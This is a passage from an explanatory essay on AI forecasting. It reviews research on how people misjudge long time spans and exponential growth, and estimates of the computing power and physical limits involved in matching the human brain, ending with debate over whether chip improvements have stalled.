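|---|---|---|
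| 1 year | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 100 years | 27.5 | 6.4 |

The curves nearly agree over the three years the experiment covered, but by a hundred years they differ by a factor of more than four. A century feels less than twice as long as a decade on the logarithmic curve, but more than five times as long on the power curve.

We don't know which curve, if either, is right at this distance. The students were also judging delays in their own lives. They would expect to be alive in three years, but very few of them will be alive in a hundred. A period that people won't live through may not feel to them like a long wait, and they may think about it differently.

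### How far ahead people can picture

Another approach is to ask people how clearly they can imagine different periods. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) reports an online survey of 572 people from 24 countries. The word "future" made them think of a point 15 years ahead on average, with a median of 10 years. Their ability to imagine the future went "dark" about 15 to 20 years ahead.

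*Thinking About the Future* (Tonn and Conrad, 2007), a second paper on the same survey, reports how clearly participants said they could imagine ten periods, from the coming year to more than a thousand years ahead. They could picture the next two to five years clearly, but ten to twenty years ahead much less clearly. The researchers had emailed the survey to their own contacts and asked them to pass it on, so the sample is far from typical. Three-quarters of the participants were American, and about the same share had at least a college degree. If anything, this probably strengthens the result, because highly educated people with an interest in the subject probably look further ahead than most.

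A larger survey also found that people seldom look far ahead. The Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, polled more than 2,800 American adults online, and more than half said they rarely or never think about the "far future", defined as 30 years from now (*Survey Finds Majority of Americans Don't Think about the Future*, 2017). The survey measured how often people think that far ahead, but someone who never does might still make a sensible estimate when asked.

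Participants in Tonn and Conrad's study could not picture the distant future clearly, but they expected humankind's future to be radically different from today. They were less sure about their own futures. They rated two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). "My future will be radically different from today" averaged 2.45, close to the middle of the scale, while the same statement about humankind's future averaged 1.99, which is clear agreement. The statements had no dates attached, so people may have had different periods in mind.

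### The end of history illusion

The best-known experiments on expecting too little change also concern people's own lives. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports studies of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire twice, first as they were at the time and then either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared what 30-year-olds predicted with what 40-year-olds remembered of the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group reported.

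The same thing happened with values such as success and security (2,717 people) and with preferences such as favourite food, favourite music and best friend (7,130 people). In a last study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. Those asked about seeing their current favourite band in ten years' time would pay $129 on average, while those asked about seeing the band that was their favourite ten years ago, at a concert in the coming week, would pay $80.

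Quoidbach and colleagues could not say what causes the illusion, but one of their two suggestions is that people may mistake a change that is hard to imagine for one that is unlikely. Imagining something new is harder than remembering something old, and people often judge how likely a thing is by how easily it comes to mind. A world with transformative AI is hard to imagine, which may be part of why the idea feels too wild.

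The psychologist Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had relied on people's memories of themselves instead of measuring actual change. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, accurate predictions will look too low. The original paper had tried to meet this objection with data from MIDUS, a long-running American survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The correlation between the two tests was 0.52. In the French sample, the correlation between current and remembered personalities was 0.51, and between current and predicted personalities it was 0.65. A higher correlation means less change, so this suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. But the two groups came from different countries and took different tests, and some of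 the apparent change between tests taken years apart comes from people's mood or carelessness on the day.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which David Berreby reported on the website Big Think. A person can expect to change a lot without expecting any particular change. Suppose each of five preferences has an independent 40% chance of changing over ten years. The best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so a sensible person answers "same" five times. Yet on average two of the five will change, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. The five answers together look like a prediction of no change, even though the person may expect some.

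The supplement to the 2013 paper gives this objection some support. The preference questions originally had four answers, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two for clarity. The standardised effect was 0.19 with two answers but only 0.06 with all four, which let people show how sure they were. But Ellenberg's point doesn't explain the whole effect. In a follow-up, 1,163 people were asked how much they had changed "as a person" over the last ten years or would change over the next ten, without having to guess at particular traits, and they still expected less change than older people remembered.

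Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three rounds of the MIDUS survey, about nine years apart, in which 2,390 adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years ahead. Only 36% expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, who first described the illusion, analysed the same survey in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020) and reached the opposite conclusion, that people underestimate how much their satisfaction will change. They pointed out that an average can stay the same while individuals' ratings rise and fall.

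Busseri and Harris (2020) showed in their reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, that the two sides were partly measuring different things. If we ignore whether lives got better or worse, people predicted a change of 0.82 points on average and experienced one of 0.97, so they expected about 15% too little. If we count the direction, they expected too much improvement. People in their thirties, forties and fifties were too hopeful, and people in their seventies were too gloomy. A 15% shortfall is a real but small bias, and it can't explain how someone could dismiss a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

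The illusion may not apply to the world at large. According to *Forever young* (2024), a paper in *Cognition*, children aged 4 to 11 also show it when they think about themselves, but it disappeared when 83 children answered questions about other people instead. The adults in Tonn and Conrad's study similarly expected more radical change for humankind than for themselves. The illusion may also depend on culture. *The Psychologist* reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura compared about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and American adults and found differences between the two countries. The illusion is therefore weak evidence about how people judge the future of AI, because that future depends on what other people will build.

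### Judging the age of the Earth

Dawkins was mainly thinking of geological time, and people do make large mistakes about it. The National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that supports the teaching of evolution, describes two studies in *Deep time is, like, really, really deep, man*. In one, only 9% of American college students placed the origin of life between 3 and 3.5 billion years ago, the accepted answer at the time. In the other, 16 of 17 school teachers put the main events in the history of life in the right order, but only seven dated the origin of life correctly and one knew when the dinosaurs died out.

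The teachers knew the order of events but had little idea how far apart they were. NCSE thinks people tend to spread important events evenly over the Earth's history, although most of the events they care about happened very recently. If the Earth's history were a twelve-hour clock, humans would appear one second before noon. People who think about human history this way might imagine great changes spaced evenly over thousands of years, and so expect the next one to be thousands of years away.

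This evidence is limited. Seventeen teachers is a tiny sample, and a wrong date for the dinosaurs may show only that someone never learned it, just as a person can be wrong about the population of Brazil without having a poor sense of number. Also, 3.5 billion years is 35 million times as long as a century. Someone who is hopeless at judging billions of years could still be good at judging a century, with the help of grandparents and history books.

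### Too short for great change, or too far away to rule anything out

If a century feels much shorter than it is, people will presumably underestimate how much can happen in it. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century. Someone who judged by the century's felt length would put the chance at only 24% on the power curve, where a century feels like 27.5 years, and at 6% on the logarithmic curve. An error of this kind could make a likely event feel absurd, although no experiment has shown that people judge chances in this way.

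The same compression can also make people too confident. On the logarithmic curve, a thousand years feels only about one and a half times as long as a hundred. Someone who is sure that such AI will arrive within a thousand years might then feel nearly as sure that it will arrive within a hundred, a tenth of the time. Andrew Ng, a sceptic, similarly blurs the two spans when he guesses that it will take hundreds or maybe thousands of years.

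In *The Fragility of Time*, Ebert and Prelec (2007) report four experiments that changed how much attention people paid to the length of a delay. Direct instructions, a visual cue and side-by-side comparisons made people more sensitive to it, and time pressure made them less so. When people became more sensitive, they valued monetary rewards in the near future more and those in the far future less. This suggests that people who neglect time undervalue rewards that are coming soon and overvalue those that are far away, so the same bias can lead to opposite errors depending on the distance. The experiments measured how much people valued a reward, not how likely they thought an event was, so the results don't transfer directly to AI forecasts.

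Construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, gives another reason to expect errors in both directions. It holds that people think about near events in concrete detail and about distant ones in general terms. Much of the experimental work concerns patience, and Kim cites studies in which people became less impatient for rewards after researchers prompted them to think abstractly. People who think of "machines that do scientific research" only in general terms may underestimate the difficulty because they overlook the power stations, clinical trials and legal disputes, or may see no way for it to happen because they overlook the steps that might lead there.

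These findings therefore can't be used to correct a forecast. If bathroom scales always read two kilos too low, we can add two kilos. If they sometimes read too low and sometimes too high, we should trust them less, but we have no reason to think we are heavier than they show. Someone who feels that transformative AI by 2126 is too wild should give that feeling less weight, and so should someone who feels that it is bound to happen. (Misjudging repeated doubling is a separate error, with a more consistent direction.)

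The experiments also apply less to the forecasts people are debating in 2026 than to the hundred-year claim. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 falls within the two to five years that Tonn and Conrad's participants could picture clearly, and Ord's median of 2038 is about where that clarity fades. On Kim and Zauberman's curve, three years still feels more than twice as long as one. These experiments therefore give little reason to blame a poor sense of time when someone doubts that AI will transform the world by 2030, though that person may still be wrong.

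## The growing pond: experiments on judging exponential growth

When people guess how large a repeatedly doubling quantity will become, they usually guess far too low. Psychologists and economists call this exponential growth bias. Unlike errors about the length of a century, this one nearly always goes in the same direction, so it could lead people to expect too little from a technology that improves by a constant factor each year.

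### Numbers, graphs and duckweed

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people a growing quantity, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. A typical series from this research runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer for 1980 is 22,026. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants in one such experiment gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

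Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described the answers well:

guess = last value × (α × yearly factor^β)^years

Here β is the share of the true growth that a person takes into account, and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. Both equal 1 for someone with no bias. Timmers and Wagenaar report in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that for most people, β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs. If α is 1, a β of 0.20 reduces the yearly factor from 2.7 to 1.2, giving a guess of about 400 for 1980.

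In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curves and found that more points made their guesses worse. One group might see 3, 20, 148 and another 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. The correct continuation was about 8,100 in each case, but the lines fitted to the students' answers imply typical guesses of roughly 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven. The five- and seven-point guesses are lower than if the students had simply extended a straight line by repeating the latest increase. Wagenaar and Timmers think people look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which get smaller when the points are closer together.

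People did much better when the series fell instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, for which the correct value five years later is 3. Among those who had to predict a value, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter answered correctly. The answer to a falling series must lie between zero and the last number, whereas the answer to a rising one may be far larger than any number shown. Population growth might therefore be easier to grasp as a fall in the land available per person.

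Wagenaar and Timmers also posed the problem without numbers, using duckweed spreading across a pond. People extrapolated exponentially, but with too small an exponent. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) cites this work as evidence that the bias persists even when growth is easier to relate to.

Suppose duckweed covered one square metre of a large pond last week and covers two today. A steady gain of one square metre a week and weekly doubling fit those two observations equally well.

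| Weeks from now | Straight-line guess (m²) | Doubling (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 64 |
| 10 | 12 | 2,048 |

After one week, the two forecasts differ by only one square metre, which an observer could easily miss. After ten weeks, the larger forecast is about 170 times the smaller.

### Loans and savings

Compound interest is the form of exponential growth that most affects people's own lives. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define the bias as a tendency to treat exponential functions as straight lines when judging them intuitively. Their formula for perceived growth is a special case of Wagenaar and Sagaria's, with α set to 1:

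perceived value = starting value × (1 + interest rate)^(β × years)

At 7% interest, $1,000 grows to about $7,600 in 30 years. Someone with a β of 0.5 would expect only about $2,760, and so would see less reason to save.

To measure the bias in real households, Stango and Zinman used a national survey from 1983, which they describe in an earlier paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*. Interviewers asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments and to guess the total cost. They then asked what interest rate those payments implied. The measure of bias is the gap between the two answers:

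bias = rate implied by the payments − rate the person stated

The most common guess for the total was $1,200. That sounds like 20% interest, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the buyer pays the debt down every month and doesn't owe the full $1,000 all year. More than 99% of errors were underestimates of the rate. The 2009 paper found that households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other household characteristics.

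This is a fairly loose measure of exponential growth bias. Simple interest on the average amount owed would be about 37%, so the mistake in the furniture question comes mostly from overlooking that the debt shrinks, not from failing to compound. Many people also seem to have named a familiar market rate, such as the 18% typical of credit cards, regardless of the total they had just given. The link with saving could partly reflect general skill with money.

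Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured the bias more directly. They paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers about the value of investments, and allowed them to use calculators or ask friends. Even so, 96% underestimated compound growth to some degree, and about a third ignored compounding completely. Levy and Tasoff describe each person's view of growth at a rate i over T periods with a single accuracy parameter, a:

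perceived multiple = (1 + a × i)^T + T × (1 − a) × i

When a is 1, the person judges the growth correctly, and when it is 0, the person expects it to follow a straight line. The median was 0.6. Counting from the duckweed's first square metre, a person with that value would guess that it will cover about 180 square metres ten weeks from now. That is much closer than the 12 square metres a straight line would give, but less than a tenth of the true figure.

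In this study, accuracy didn't correlate with education or age, and showing people a graph didn't improve it. In the 1983 survey, by contrast, better-educated people made clearly smaller errors, perhaps because the furniture question also tested ordinary arithmetic and knowledge of loans. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work in which even people with more mathematical training showed the bias.

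Ignoring compounding also causes errors when growth is slow but lasts a long time. Someone who ignores it would expect an economy growing at 3% a year to be four times as large after a century, when it would be nineteen times as large.

### The spread of COVID-19

In March 2020 exponential growth was in the news every day, so researchers could test whether this made people better at judging it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 Swiss university students, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 infections. One version of the question asked how many cases there would be in 30 days if they grew by 26% a day. The correct answer is about a million. The median guess was 15,000, and 90% of the students who saw this version guessed too low.

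Other students were told that the same epidemic doubled every three days. Their median guess was 256,000, and 67% guessed too low. On Stango and Zinman's formula, the two groups' medians correspond to β values of about 0.39 and 0.80, respectively. A doubling time is easier to use because 30 days contain ten doublings, which most people can work out in their heads, at least roughly, whereas multiplying by 1.26 thirty times takes a calculator.

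The students did best when the question asked for a time instead of a number of cases. The median student correctly answered that it would take 30 days to reach a million infections, whichever way the growth was described. Part of this improvement comes from the units. A person who expects 256,000 cases on day 30 is only two doublings short of a million, so they are off by a factor of four in cases but only about a week in time.

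Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. In a further analysis of the same experiment, *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele report that 83% of the students given the daily growth rate thought most other participants had guessed too low, yet most of them had guessed too low themselves.

Lammers and colleagues ran three studies with Americans in the same month. In one, people estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They put the early figures too high and the later ones too low, so their estimates formed nearly a straight line. Someone who hadn't followed the news might also give a flat series of guesses, so this result is weaker evidence of bias than errors on a question that supplies the figures. In another study, a short warning that cases kept doubling every three days partly corrected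 the error.

In the last study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then guessed the number 15 days ahead. Those who first guessed the figures for days 3, 6, 9 and 12 gave final estimates 173% higher than those who went straight to day 15. This approach had not helped in the Dutch experiments, where people had to find the growth factor themselves and then applied the same overly small factor at every step. Working step by step seems to help only when people already know the right factor.

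Logarithmic charts can also reduce the error. Equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiples, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. With average growth of 31% a day, guesses from logarithmic charts were close to the right answer, while guesses from ordinary charts were too low. The advantage was smaller for faster epidemics. Guesses from ordinary charts were worst when the axis went up to 10,000, which squashed the early growth against the bottom. These results fit with *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), which found in an experiment on 521 people that people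 extend straight lines accurately.

### Kurzweil's "intuitive linear" view

Ray Kurzweil used a similar idea to argue that people expect far too little of technology. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that most people take an "intuitive linear" view of the future, assuming that change will continue at today's rate because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. Kurzweil thought the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, rather than 100. The total is 20,460 years if progress in the first decade runs at twice the starting rate and doubles each decade to reach 1,024 times that rate in the tenth.

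The experiments support his claim about intuition but not the figure of 20,000 years, which depends on whether progress doubles every decade. Infections and dollars are easy to count, but there is no agreed unit of technological progress, and a computer with twice the processing power isn't necessarily twice as useful. The bias affects people who extrapolate by eye much more than those who calculate. An economist who works out where a trend would lead and then explains why it will stop isn't making the mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria found.

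These experiments used abstract series, loans and epidemics, and none involved AI, so they can't show how much people underestimate AI progress, or whether those who follow it closely underestimate it less. Researchers could test this by showing people several years of AI results, asking for a forecast, and comparing it with what happened. Even then, people might forecast low because they expect progress to slow, so the researchers would have to ask about that separately.

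### When growth flattens

Exponential growth in the real world runs into limits. At 26% a day, the 974 infections in the Swiss experiment would outnumber the people on Earth after 69 days. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the processes people describe as exponential have a limited carrying capacity, so a logistic curve may describe them better in the long run. A logistic curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential one, then levels off.

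A reasonable expectation that an epidemic would slow down probably doesn't explain the low guesses. The Dutch researchers told participants to assume that nothing would interrupt the growth. In the Swiss experiment, such an expectation should have affected both groups, but the median guess rose from 15,000 to 256,000 when only the description changed.

Forecasters who have learned about the bias may overcorrect. Suppose the pond has room for only 2,048 square metres of duckweed, and growth slows in proportion to the space already taken.

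| Weeks from now | Endless doubling (m²) | Limited pond (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 31.5 |
| 7 | 256 | 228 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 32,768 | 1,928 |

An observer in week 4 who extends a straight line from the last two weeks will predict about 190 square metres for week 14, a tenth of the true figure. One who assumes continued doubling will predict about 32,000, nearly 17 times the true figure. Henry Adams overestimated in the same way when he extrapolated from coal output.

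The sign of a flattening curve is that the ratio of each value to the one before keeps falling, which bends the line on a logarithmic chart. In the logistic model, the growth rate at any point is:

current rate = initial rate × (1 − current size ÷ limit)

At 1% of the limit, an initial growth rate of 26% a day has fallen only to about 25.7%. No real count of infections is accurate enough to show the difference. At 10% of the limit the rate is about 23.4%, a drop that a few days of slow reporting could still explain, although the quantity can now double at most three more times. Early data therefore fit both curves, even though their forecasts differ enormously. A falling growth rate doesn't settle which forecast is right either, because growth may pick up again. Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies flatten, but argued that new ones take over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes.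 We can't tell from the old curve whether a successor will arrive in time, because that depends on engineering.

Knowledge from outside the data is often more useful. Anyone who can measure the pond knows roughly when the duckweed must slow down, even while it is still doubling every week. For AI, we can similarly ask how much electricity, money and chip production further growth would need, and whether better methods could reduce those needs. The curve's shape also depends on what it measures. A score out of 100 has to flatten as it nears 100, even if the AI systems taking the test keep improving, while the length of task that AI can complete has no built-in maximum.

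## The human brain as a test of whether physics forbids it

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. People prove theorems, design bridges and run companies on that power. As far as anyone can tell, brains obey the same laws of physics as everything else. About eight billion human brains exist, so those laws can't forbid a system of that size and power from doing general intellectual work.

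The brain is better evidence about AI than birds were about human flight, because the brain already does the work that people doubt a machine could do. A ten-kilogram condor doesn't show that a machine can carry a man, who is several times heavier.

### From brains to machines

The brain's existence proves only that brains are possible. To conclude that people could build a machine with the same abilities, we also have to assume that the brain's intellectual work is a kind of computation that other materials could carry out equally well, and that people are capable of building it.

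Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the assumption about computation in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that the brain is a kind of complex system that no mathematical model can capture well enough to reproduce its behaviour. Computers can run only mathematical models, so on this view no computer will ever have general intelligence. But even if they are right about modelling, their argument, like Newcomb's, rules out only one method. Their conclusion follows only if a machine has to imitate a brain to do a brain's work. Aeroplanes don't imitate the muscles of birds, and today's AI systems write working software without modelling any programmer's brain.

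The physicist Roger Penrose has a different objection. He thinks human mathematical understanding isn't computation and depends on physics nobody has discovered yet. If so, ordinary computers can't match it, but a machine that used the same physics might.

Whether people can build such a machine is harder to settle from first principles. Something can exist in nature and remain beyond our engineering for a long time. Bacteria are everywhere, for example, but nobody has built a living one from raw chemicals. But evolution produced brains by trial and error, and AI developers work in a partly similar way, since they train systems on examples and often can't explain how the result works. Building such a machine may therefore not require a complete theory of the brain.

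### How much computing power would match a brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, assumed that a powerful enough computer could do any cognitive task a brain can, and tried to estimate how powerful it would have to be. He was a philosopher by training who worked at Open Philanthropy, and he consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

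The approach Carlsmith trusts most, the "mechanistic method", estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Much of this computing goes to modelling the synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. A simple version starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith finds this range plausible, although some of the experts he consulted were more sceptical. He sees reasons the true figure might be higher or lower, and finds those for a lower figure stronger.

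The "functional method" starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do fairly well, then scales up the computing power used to cover the whole brain. For example, if a program running at 10^13 FLOP per second could replace 1% of the brain, the whole brain would need 10^15. Researchers have tried this with the retina and the visual cortex, but the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and nobody is sure exactly what the visual cortex does. Carlsmith takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. He also mentions estimates based on how much information the brain's parts send to each other, but he hadn't vetted them.

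Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. These figures differ by a factor of a million, so the estimate is very rough. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers, and that it is easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that less would not be.

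In 2020, NVIDIA's V100 AI chip delivered about 10^14 FLOP per second and cost around $10,000. NVIDIA's later H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, delivers about 10^15, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Newer chips are faster.

One H100 can't replace a person, though. It has 80 gigabytes of memory, and storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

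The computer would also need the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. Developers get such software by training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. One image-recognition program needed about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but about 10^19, a billion times more, to learn how. Carlsmith therefore stresses that his estimate gives no date for AI as capable as the brain. (His colleague Ajeya Cotra used it as one ingredient in a forecast that does.)

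### The heat cost of erasing a bit

Carlsmith's "limit method" uses thermodynamics to put a ceiling on the estimate. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces some heat. A bit of memory can be in either of two states, and erasing it puts it into one fixed state whatever it held before. A system's entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of states it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit reduces W from 2 to 1 and so lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and at temperature T this requires a certain amount of heat:

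minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A watt is one joule per second, so the brain's 20 watts could pay for at most

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second.

Experiments support Landauer's figure, although some philosophers of physics consider his reasoning circular. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong, Jeffrey Bokor and colleagues flipped a magnetic bit at room temperature using 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, 44% above the minimum. The minimum applies only to very slow erasure, and faster erasure uses more energy.

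To get a ceiling on computing power from this, we have to assume that the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP a computer would need to reproduce what it does. A computer with 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second would then be enough. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher but doesn't regard the argument as conclusive. One gap is that Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, and some of what the brain does might not erase any.

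The ceiling is about seven million times Carlsmith's central figure, but even a requirement near it would be physically possible to meet. If matching one brain took 10^21 FLOP per second, a million H100s could supply it. They would draw 700 megawatts and cost $30 billion at the 2023 price. That price would stop anyone from buying them to replace one worker.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Landauer's limit doesn't apply to all computing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which lose no information and so have no minimum amount of heat they must release. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones. In practice every computer makes errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits, which releases heat.

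Other laws limit even a perfectly reversible computer. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked in 2000 how fast a computer weighing one kilogram could possibly run. According to quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, and this sets a maximum speed:

operations per second ≤ 2E ÷ (π × ħ)

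Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, E would be mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory would then be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if only one in ten billion operations produced an error, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

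Lloyd also worked out a figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10^15 operations per second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. A FLOP is made up of many of these simple logical operations, but even at 10,000 per FLOP, the result is 10^21 times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Lloyd added that nobody may ever get near these limits. They are so far above anything in use that we can learn almost nothing from them about which computers people will build, only that the laws he considered allow vastly more computing power than today's machines have.

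### How much better current chips can get

Nearly all of today's processors use a technology called CMOS, which represents information as electric charge on tiny transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it can become. They counted the energy that goes into switching transistors and into charging the wires between them:

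energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They gave each quantity a range. For example, they put the energy of a switch between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. The energy has to be above the limit because a transistor must hold its state reliably. They allowed between 30 and 3,000 switches for one operation on 4-bit numbers, and a voltage between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. Then they drew values from these ranges many times to get a distribution for the total.

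Its centre is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation either way spanning about 40 to 1,000 times that efficiency. The table compares how much computation 20 watts would power in each case.

| Source of the figure | On 20 watts, per second |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's H100 | 3 × 10^13 FLOP |
| Human brain, Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 FLOP |
| Best CMOS chip, Ho and colleagues' central figure | 6 × 10^15 FLOP |
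| Landauer limit at body temperature | 7 × 10^21 bit erasures |

By the central estimates, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as an H100, but the best possible CMOS chip would be about six times as efficient as the brain. Carlsmith's range is so wide that the H100 could already be slightly more efficient than the brain or thousands of times less efficient.

Better chips would also make the expensive case cheaper. At the CMOS limit, meeting a requirement of 10^21 FLOP per second would take 3.4 megawatts instead of 700. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $340 an hour, about what a good lawyer charges.

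The energy efficiency of processors has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years from the H100's release in 2022, so progress with CMOS would stop in the early 2040s. Any later improvement would have to come from a design that Ho and colleagues left out, such as reversible circuits, optical connections or chips that do arithmetic inside the memory. Nobody knows whether any of these will work well enough to replace CMOS.

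### Dettmers's case that hardware has run out

Engineers may stop well short of the theoretical limit. Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that they have almost stopped already. His view carries weight because he works on the problem directly, as a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI known for methods that let large AI models run on modest hardware.

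He starts with the fact that a computer has to move numbers as well as do arithmetic on them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data, so designers devote more and more of each chip to memory. Ho and colleagues' figures support his argument. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one bit from memory outside the chip takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

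Dettmers thinks that GPUs, the chips most used for AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, in his account, improvements have come from features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory and numbers stored in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects the gains from better ways of connecting chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. This matters because each equal step in AI performance requires multiplying resources by a constant factor. Better GPUs used to provide much of that increase, and without them developers have to pay for all of it. In December 2025 he predicted that this kind of scaling had one or two years left.

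Some of the evidence supports Dettmers. Ho and colleagues cite an industry forecast in which the spacing of transistor gates shrinks only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037, which is very slow by past standards. Their 200-fold figure is an upper limit that manufacturers may not reach. But Dettmers also makes a claim about cost, and chips can become cheaper without becoming better. The electricity an H100 uses over five years costs about $3,000. Ho and colleagues say power costs are becoming comparable to the cost of making such chips, before the producer's markup. This suggests that much of the $30,000 price was profit, which competition could reduce.

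He also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't take in enough energy to support two larger brains. If that's true, it limits what evolution could do with primates. Data centres don't face this constraint, and one drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

His conclusion rests partly on his definition of AGI, which he thinks should include the ability to do physical work. He doubts that robots will learn such work cheaply, because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. Most definitions of AGI leave physical work out, so this objection doesn't apply to them. He still expects people to use AI everywhere, as they do computers and the internet, and in January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

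### The replies to Dettmers

Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software work at Together AI, an AI computing provider, published a reply within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs, such as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, often used only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and companies running finished models often used less than 10%. He added that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, so the effect of the newest and largest clusters had yet to appear.

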